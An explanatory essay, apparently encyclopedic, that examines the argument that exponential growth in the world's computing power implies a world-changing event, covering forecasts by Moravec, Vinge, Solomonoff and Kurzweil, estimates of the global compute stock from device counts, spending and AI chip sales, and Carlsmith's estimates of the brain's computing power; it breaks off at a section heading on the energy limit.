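# Does exponential growth in the world's computing power imply world-changing events?

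## The argument from growing computing power

Computer scientists and futurists have put forward versions of the argument from growing computing power since the 1970s. The combined speed of the world's computers has grown exponentially for decades. Defenders of the argument reason that if this trend continues, machines will before long do more calculating than all human brains together, and that this much thinking must change the world. The best-known version is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil set 2045 as the year of "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Critics have disputed nearly every step, especially the inference from fast hardware to intelligent behaviour.

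### Terms

Compute means either computing power or the amount of calculation done with it. Engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations, so a machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that runs for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP. Earlier writers count "instructions" or "calculations" per second. These units differ from FLOP/s but are close enough for an argument that tolerates errors of a factor of ten.

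The compute stock is the combined speed of either all computers or all AI chips in existence at a given time, depending on the writer. Analysts often measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would give the same speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a stock of 15 million, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The flow into the stock is the computing power of the AI chips that makers sell each quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that this flow is doubling every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

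Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Suppose a hypothetical world's computers together perform 10²¹ FLOP/s, and this stock of computing power doubles every year. It will be eight times its starting size after three years, about a thousand times (1,024) after ten, and about a million times after twenty. In general, the stock after t years is the starting stock multiplied by 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. If the doubling time were two years, the stock would grow by a factor of 32 in a decade instead of 1,024. If the stock grew linearly, by 10²¹ FLOP/s each year, it would be eleven times its starting size after ten years. In exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as the whole stock before it, so people who live through the early part tend to be surprised by the later part.

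A world-changing event is a change in human affairs at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in eighteenth-century Britain and changed how most people work, where they live and how long they live. Some defenders of the argument have a much larger change in mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected one "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". A change could easily meet the definition used here without being that large.

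### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The compute stock has been doubling at a measured rate.
2. It will go on doubling.
3. A human brain is worth a certain number of FLOP/s, so the stock passes all human brains together on a date that one can calculate.
4. Software will use the hardware about as well as brains use theirs.
5. That much machine thinking changes the world.

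Only premise 1 is an observation. Premise 2 is a forecast, and the usual objection to it is that exponential growth always eventually reaches a limit, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food.

Premise 3 converts computing speed into a number of minds. In the invented world above, if matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and there are eight billion people, the target is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or 8,000 times the starting stock. Reaching it takes thirteen doublings, or thirteen years. If the brain figure were a thousand times too low, the date would be only ten years later, because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. Defenders of the argument rely heavily on this tolerance for error, but it has limits. *Global computing capacity*, a forum post that passes on older figures from the research project AI Impacts, gives estimates of the brain ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. With that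 range, the crossing could fall anywhere from roughly the present to the end of the twenty-second century.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, which its own defenders treat as a separate matter. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and says the software is even more important. Kurzweil expects researchers to copy the software's design from the brain, using scanners whose resolution also improves exponentially. Vinge thought the software would more likely take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

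Premise 5 also implicitly assumes that people will use enough of the hardware for thinking. The world's computers include phones showing videos and consoles running games, and computing power equal to ten billion brains would change very little if it were used only to play videos.

### Three conclusions

Writers draw three different conclusions from these premises and often slide from one to another.

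The boldest version of the argument predicts that the world will change around a particular year. It needs every premise, and a number for each. It is also the easiest to check, and a wrong doubling time or a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power is enough to make the prediction fail.

Showing that a world-changing event is likely requires less than showing that it is certain. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 59% chance that all five are true. At 80% each, the result is 33%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. The calculation leaves out other routes to a world-changing event, so it gives only a minimum probability for one.

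The dilemma is that either the doubling stops fairly soon or the world changes, and it does not need premise 2. Anyone who is sure that chip-making is about to reach its limits can still accept it. It rules out a future in which compute doubles every year or so for another half century and human life carries on much as before. Even a large underestimate of the compute required would only delay the change by some number of doublings. Vinge reports that the most pessimistic participants at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of the day was ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. About 33 doublings would close that gap. The dilemma still depends on premises 4 and 5, though, because no number of doublings helps if nobody ever writes the right program.

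So if the predicted date passes without the event, the prediction is wrong but the dilemma is unaffected. A defender who then relies on the dilemma can no longer claim to know when the event will happen.

### Solomonoff, Vinge and Moravec

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, has the earliest claim to the calculation, based on his own recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) that he wrote it up in 1974. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations per second and charted the cost of transistors, which was falling a hundredfold every decade. He concluded that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers might match a brain, for a few billion dollars and with about ten years of effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, already disputed premise 4, because he thought the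 machines of the day were fast enough and the theory was lacking.

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine inference, turned this argument into a model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price halved about every four years. He estimated that at most several thousand people drive computer science forward, so ten thousand such machines would match them. On these assumptions, the machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and about $100 million in 2025, after ten halvings.

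From that point he let the machines join the research. His two equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community as 1. The compute that a dollar buys is x, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant A is set to 0.173 so that a community of size 1 halves the price of compute every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes growth accelerate, because a larger community lowers the price of compute faster, and cheaper compute buys a larger community. As a result, c reaches infinity in a finite time. With spending of ten million dollars a year, that takes about 11 years, until around 2036.

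Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, and he claimed only that the research community would become at least a hundred times larger. His case for premise 5 is to ask the reader to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, lasers, fission and computers all arriving in a single year. He admitted that, beyond the technologies already in sight, the forecast of falling prices rests on faith in past performance. He also admitted that somebody first had to find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. His essay estimates the timing of software and hardware separately, and the year 2036 comes from the hardware estimate alone.

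Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, gave the argument its most dramatic form in a paper for a NASA symposium. He based his forecast mainly on the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the trigger would be the quality of minds rather than the number of brain equivalents, because one machine cleverer than people could design a cleverer one. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design. This is an early version of the dilemma, with a causal link between its halves, since the doubling would end without machine intelligence.

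Moravec (1998) gave the fullest early defence of premise 4 in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which claimed that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster machines. In robot vision, his own field, a program running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) could track a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He explained AI's disappointing history the same way. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers worked throughout on machines of about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. Once their machines began doubling in power every year, programs started to read text and recognise speech.

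The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from tasks that Moravec picked himself. Algorithms and training data improved over the same years, so we cannot tell how much of the progress came from hardware, and he credits computer chess partly to "a handful of good ideas". He estimated the computing power of the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a hundred times his estimate from the early 1970s, and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. He compares the advance of computers to a flood slowly rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was flooded first. Chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks.

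### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil offered a reason for the trend that the others extrapolated. His law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to build the next. In 2001 he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century on a scale where steady exponential growth gives a straight line, and the points curved upward. The doubling time had fallen from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote.

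*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, derives this curve in two rounds. Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed, since better computers help people design better computers:

V = c₁W

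dW/dt = c₂V

Substitution gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If c₁c₂ were 0.35 per year, knowledge and speed would both double about every two years indefinitely.

The second round adds money. Let N be the resources that the world spends on computation, and let them grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to speed times resources:

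N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which is proportional to N, so every time spending doubles, the doubling time of computer speed halves. He writes that cheaper computing attracts more money and that more money makes computing cheaper, but his equations include only the second effect. N grows at the fixed rate c₄ whatever happens to V, so the model assumes the continued growth in spending that a sceptic about premise 2 would question.

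Kurzweil's conclusion also depends on new knowledge being proportional to computing speed. He calls this assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. He also considers a stronger relationship, dW/dt = W^a with a above 1, in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, much as in Solomonoff's model. He rejects that outcome because matter and energy appear finite. He does not consider a below 1, the case in which each advance makes the next one harder to find. If a is one half, knowledge grows only as the square of time when resources are constant. When resources grow exponentially, knowledge grows exponentially rather than double-exponentially. His conclusion therefore requires that returns to knowledge not diminish, but the appendix offers no measurement of those returns, W has no unit, and nobody has observed c₂.

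What Kurzweil does have is a curve that he fitted to the machines. With S as calculations per second per $1,000, it reads:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

This formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049. Kurzweil assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that humanity's ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. On his curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all humanity around 2049. If the doubling time stayed at its 2000 value, those dates would be 2026 and around 2066. The assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking therefore brings the later date forward by seventeen years.

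These dates are for the computing power that $1,000 buys, but Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on total spending. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the steps from the book. Kurzweil projects that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Each year's new machines would then match the computing power of all living human brains. He doesn't call this the Singularity because he thinks it doesn't yet expand human intelligence deeply enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects a year's production to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. With spending still at a trillion dollars a year, however, his own curve gives only about 24 million times in 2045 and doesn't reach a billion until around 2049.

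AI Impacts found Kurzweil's threshold harder to defend than his arithmetic. A billion might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened by then, but Kurzweil gives no clear reason why adding a machine workforce equal to the whole human race every year would not already transform the world in the early 2030s. AI Impacts also noted that he compares a year's new hardware with all existing human brains, a small error if machines last only a few years. In his later book, Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045 but now describes it as people connecting their brains directly to AI and enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold".

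## How the world's computing power is measured

Premise 1 depends on measuring the world's computing power. No public body keeps a count, so analysts have estimated it in three ways. Some listed the world's devices and added up their speeds, some divided hardware spending by the price of a unit of speed, and some worked out how many AI chips the makers have sold. The three methods give very different growth rates, partly because they cover different machines.

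### Counting devices

The most thorough inventory is Hilbert and López's *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), which tracks 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. It covers storage and communication as well as computing, so the technologies range from books and vinyl records to supercomputers. For computing, Hilbert and López estimated the capacity of each type of installed hardware in millions of instructions per second and added up the types. They used about 300 sources for this part alone.

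The estimates cover general-purpose and application-specific computers separately. General-purpose computers are machines whose users decide what to do with them, such as personal computers, servers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers are chips that do one job inside another device, such as the controller in a microwave oven or the graphics processing unit (GPU) that draws the picture on a monitor.

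Their original tally, from 2011, put the capacity of general-purpose computers in 2007 at 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. That capacity had grown by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. The 2012 article revised the growth rate to 61% and put the total capacity of general-purpose computers and application-specific chips at 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. General-purpose computers made up only 3% of this total, down from 41% in 1986. The capacity of application-specific chips had grown by 86% a year, doubling every 13 months, and by 2007 most of it was in GPUs.

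The world's total computing power was 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 1986. It grew 31-fold by 1993, another 80-fold by 2000 and another 109-fold by 2007. That is about 81% a year over the whole period, or a doubling every 14 months. Growth sped up from each seven-year period to the next, much as one would expect from Kurzweil's double exponential. But some of the acceleration comes from the changing mix of machines. As a fast-growing type of machine makes up more of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if no type's growth rate does.

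Hilbert and López's list of general-purpose computers is complete, but among application-specific chips they counted only GPUs, microcontrollers and digital signal processors, because they only wanted to show that this group was the larger one. Their 2007 total therefore leaves out some computing power. They made estimates for only four years and stopped at 2007 because it was the last year with reliable global statistics. They measured what the hardware could do at full speed rather than its actual use.

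### Dividing spending by price

Estimating a later figure requires repeating the inventory, extending its trend or finding a shortcut. In February 2014, Vipul Naik extended the trend from Hilbert and López's figures and estimated that the world's computers could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. Seven more years of growth at 81% a year would have taken the 2007 total to about 1.3 × 10²², near the bottom of his range.

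AI Impacts (2016) tested this projection by estimating what the hardware would cost. The cheapest computing hardware it knew of, GPUs, cost about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s), or $1 a year if hardware lasts three years. At that price, keeping 10²² FLOP/s in service, the bottom of Naik's range, would cost $10 trillion a year. That was about 13% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year (then about $80 trillion). The top of the range would cost about thirteen times GWP. The actual cost would have been higher, because the calculation uses the cheapest hardware available. The test assumes that one instruction per second is worth about one FLOP/s. If many of the instructions in Hilbert and López's inventory were simpler than that, the hardware could have been cheaper.

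AI Impacts then used the same prices to make its own estimate:

1. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that money buys between 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. If hardware lasts three years and people bought as much in each of the two years before, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The range in step 1 is wide because market researchers disagree about how much the world spends on hardware. For 2009, one reported revenue of $193 billion and another about $320 billion.

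Step 3 multiplies by three, which is right only if people buy the same amount of computing power every year. If purchases double every year, last year's were half of this year's and those of the year before were a quarter, so the stock is 1.75 times this year's purchases. For a given amount of spending this year, faster growth therefore means a smaller stock. AI Impacts also noted that much hardware is not the cheapest available. It allowed for these points, and for others that would raise the estimate, by lowering the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

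That number was below Hilbert and López's total for 2007, and AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world had lost computing power since then. It therefore raised the lower end, and its published estimate for the end of 2015 is 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Only the upper end is based on spending, since the lower end comes from the 2007 total.

The estimate implies that the world's computing power grew by between 0% and 25% a year after 2007, far below the earlier rates. AI Impacts found this surprising and could not explain it. It suggested that hardware prices might have started falling more slowly, that spending might have dropped, or that the 2007 figure might be too high. If the inventory had overstated the 2007 stock tenfold, growth up to 2015 would have been between 18% and 72% a year. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015, so the estimate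 is weak evidence that growth collapsed. The test of Naik's projection is more reliable, because his lowest figure was more than six times the top of AI Impacts' range.

### Counting AI chips

The AI boom has made a narrower count possible. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI accelerators (processors that firms buy to train and run AI models) designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now also includes the Chinese designer Cambricon.

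Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the numbers, mainly from revenue and prices. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. The paper splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by the model's average price. For example, if Nvidia took $14 billion in a quarter from H100s at $28,000 each, it sold 500,000 of them. Google gets its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom. The paper estimates a TPU's price from what it costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin, which is around 60% of the price, so a chip costing $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Amazon's numbers are inferred largely from the size of its data centres. Huawei's come from outside analysts, whose totals for 2025 range from 200,000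 to about 800,000 chips.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive provide a check on the estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model of You and colleagues gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimates for Amazon were much less reliable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed some numbers, the estimate for its Trainium2 chip fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so even this large correction for one of the smaller makers removed only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of the world total.

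To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides the peak speed of each by the peak speed of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales in H100e from 2022 to late 2025, which assumes exponential growth. The slope of the line gives 3.3-fold growth a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling time of seven months (six to eight). The interval covers the scatter of the points around the line, but not the possibility that the growth rate changed during the period. Epoch AI reports a longer doubling time of nine months for sales since 2024.

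The two rates differ mostly because a trend line that starts in 2022 includes the surge in sales in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, while one that starts in 2024 does not. The choice hardly matters over a single year, but over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies sales by about 390, and 2.5-fold annual growth by about 98.

The trend describes new chips, but the argument is about the total stock of chips. The two grow at the same rate only when growth is steady, and it has not been. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's table add up to about 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025. The stock therefore grew more than fourfold in 2024 and about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that new installations grew 2.7-fold in 2025,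 which is also slower than the fitted trend. After a boom, the stock can grow faster than new installations for a while because the old stock is small compared with what firms are adding. If installations settle at a steady rate of growth, the stock's growth will fall to that rate.

Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 15 million H100e was lower because it used Nvidia revenue only up to October 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling two million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the quarter before and a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025. If sales across the industry grew 2.5-fold a year from about four million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, cumulative sales passed 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

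AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI-relevant compute will grow tenfold from March 2025 to reach 100 million H100e in December 2027, which implies about 10 million at the start. Epoch AI's quarterly table adds up to a similar total for March 2025, 9.6 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had independent data, since both had to rely on the little public information about chip shipments.

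### What the chip figures leave out

A sold chip may not be running yet, because firms first have to install it in a data centre. This took one cloud company, CoreWeave, about three months in early 2025. Of the 20 million H100e sold, about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Chips also wear out, and Epoch AI does not subtract the ones that do. This makes little difference for now, since the total would have been only about 8% smaller even if every chip sold before 2024 had failed by the end of 2025. The difference stays small only while sales grow quickly. If sales levelled off, cumulative sales would keep rising while the number of working chips stopped growing, and the gap would widen every year.

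None of the methods measures how much the machines are used. A stock of 20 million H100e gives the chips' combined peak speed, but chips that sit idle half the time do only half the calculations. Like an error in the brain figure, a constant shortfall matters little, because halving the stock delays the date of reaching any given level by only one doubling time. A shortfall that changes over the years matters more, because it makes measured growth faster or slower than growth in the calculations actually done.

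The H100e unit also depends on the number format used to measure speed. Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers because AI developers now widely use them to train and run models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rated speed in this format as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so 20 million H100e come to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. Chips usually run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so the same stock would provide only about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The choice of format matters a great deal when comparing AI chips with other computers or with brains, but rarely when comparing AI chips with one another, since most of them slow down in the same proportion.

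Another weakness of H100e is that they don't account for memory. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and the rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth. Suppose a chip can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second but fetch only three trillion bytes per second. A program that needs one new byte for every hundred operations can then run at no more than 300 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the chip's rated speed. A faster processor with the same memory would score higher in H100e but run this program no faster. You et al. put Nvidia's H200 in the same category as the H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI accepts that H100e are an imperfect proxy, because a chip's performance in use can differ from its specifications, but considers operations per second the most useful single measure.

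The largest omission from Epoch AI's totals is every other kind of computer, including phones, personal computers, ordinary servers and even Nvidia's gaming GPUs, some of which people use for AI. It is hard to tell how much this matters without a new inventory. In round numbers, five billion phones at 10¹² FLOP/s each would add 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is an eighth of Epoch AI's total for 2025 and about nine times its total for 2022.

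### Why the series do not form one curve

It is tempting to plot the three sets of figures on one chart and draw a line through four decades.

| Source | Machines counted | Unit | Stock | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | General-purpose computers and three kinds of embedded chip | Instructions per second | 1.96 × 10²⁰ in 2007 | 81% a year, 1986–2007 |
| AI Impacts | All hardware, for an assumed life of three years | FLOP/s, at 2015 GPU prices | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ in 2015 | 0–25% a year since 2007 |
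| Epoch AI | Dedicated AI chips, all sales since 2022 | 8-bit FLOP/s | About 4 × 10²² in 2025 | 3.3-fold a year for sales since 2022, 2.5-fold since 2024 |

A single curve joining AI Impacts' estimate for 2015 to Epoch AI's table would be meaningless. The table adds up to about 280,000 H100e, or 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, by the end of 2022. If the curve started from the top of AI Impacts' range, the world's computing power would appear to fall by more than 60% between 2015 and 2022, then rise seventyfold in three years. The fall would come entirely from leaving out phones, servers and graphics cards, which people kept buying throughout. The change of unit would also distort the curve, because in 2015 FLOP/s normally meant 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, in which the AI chips of 2025 would score a quarter of their 8-bit figure or less.

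Growth rates measured for AI chips don't necessarily apply to the world's computing power as a whole. AI chips began as a small part of the total, and a small part can grow very fast without adding much to the whole. Suppose AI chips grow 2.5-fold a year and everything else grows by 25%. If AI chips make up a tenth of the stock, the whole stock grows by about 38% in the next year. If they make up nine-tenths, it grows by about 138%. A doubling time of seven or nine months for AI chips therefore applies to all computers only once AI chips dominate the total, and nobody has measured whether they now do.

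Defenders of the argument can reply that the relevant quantity is the computing power of AI chips rather than the total, because AI software doesn't run on microwave ovens and pocket calculators. That is a fair reason to prefer Epoch AI's series. But using it means giving up the long record that made the argument persuasive to Moravec and Kurzweil, at least as evidence about the compute stock. The AI chip series begins in 2022, and its growth rate has already fallen by more than half since 2023. A forecast that starts from the 20 million H100e of 2025 needs a growth rate from the same series, which covers only about four years of an investment boom.

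## How much computing a human brain does

Converting the world's computing power into a number of minds requires a figure for how much computing one brain does. That figure can't be looked up like the rated speed of a chip, because brain cells exchange electrical pulses and chemicals rather than multiplying numbers. Every published figure is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. These estimates differ by many factors of ten, partly because writers mean different things by "what a brain does".

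*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most careful treatment of the question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. One of his examples is taking a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, and doing it as well as an average referee. The machine only has to match the brain's results, so it may work quite differently inside. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when you know of only one other bridge. You can count the bricks in that bridge to find a number that is enough, but a better design might need fewer. He also assumes that somebody has written the software, and that the machine has enough memory and internal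 wiring to keep its processors busy.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith relies most on a method that estimates the cost of imitating the signals between brain cells. A neuron, the kind of cell that does most of the brain's signalling, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire. The calculation has four steps:

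1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second.
3. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times a second.
4. Imitating one arrival takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, so the whole brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Step 2 accounts for much of the gap between Carlsmith and earlier writers, many of whom assumed 10 or 100 spikes a second. Kurzweil gets 10¹⁶ by assuming that each of 10¹⁴ connections performs 200 calculations a second, because a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset. That rate is a maximum, not an average. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹⁴.

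The lower end of step 4 treats a spike as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Some researchers think how this effect rises and fades also matters, and one estimate puts its computation at 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for mechanisms he may have missed.

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists have models of this that range from very crude to very detailed, and Carlsmith scaled several of them up to 10¹¹ neurons:

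| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane | 1,200 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Seven-layer neural network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond | 10²¹ FLOP/s |

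Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations include more detail than the brain's abilities depend on. The last row is the strongest evidence against this view. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and they needed a large network to do it accurately. Carlsmith gives this limited weight because it was a single unpublished result and because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably be enough. He adds that a system can take a lot of computing to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane is one example.

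Much of the remaining doubt concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, because they can process signals before those reach the cell body. Carlsmith reports an argument by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, that this processing adds little to the computing needed. A simple model of a neuron might add up 1,000 inputs and then do one further calculation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body does it with their ten outputs, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so branching can raise the total at most about elevenfold. But both models process every input at every time step. A program that works on a synapse only when a spike arrives, yet recalculates every branch each millisecond, could need 100 or 1,000 times more computing than one without branches.

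Carlsmith expects that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, also fits within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he is less sure of this. He judges that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise.

His experts often disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the complexity of biology and ask for evidence that any detail can safely be left out. A complete working model of a small nervous system would help settle this, but in 2020 nobody had one even for a worm with 302 neurons, whose wiring researchers had mapped by 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours,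 but that it is still unresolved which biological details are necessary.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

One can avoid the question of detail by starting with a part of the brain whose job computers already do and scaling up the computing power they use. Moravec got his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second this way. He estimated that software could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled that up to the whole brain.

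Moravec's method has two weaknesses. The retina is between a thousandth and a millionth of the brain, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use or the number of neurons or synapses, so his retina estimate could imply anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. He also assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it can also, for example, anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith estimates that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. But nobody has shown that doing what the retina does requires networks that large.

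Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, which he summarises in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guesses about how much of the visual cortex this kind of task occupies and how much more compute a network would need to do it as well as a person. A middle case assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that the network would need a hundred times more compute. If the visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, this gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The most demanding case gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith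 calls the guesses "very made-up" and takes the results only as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

### The energy limit

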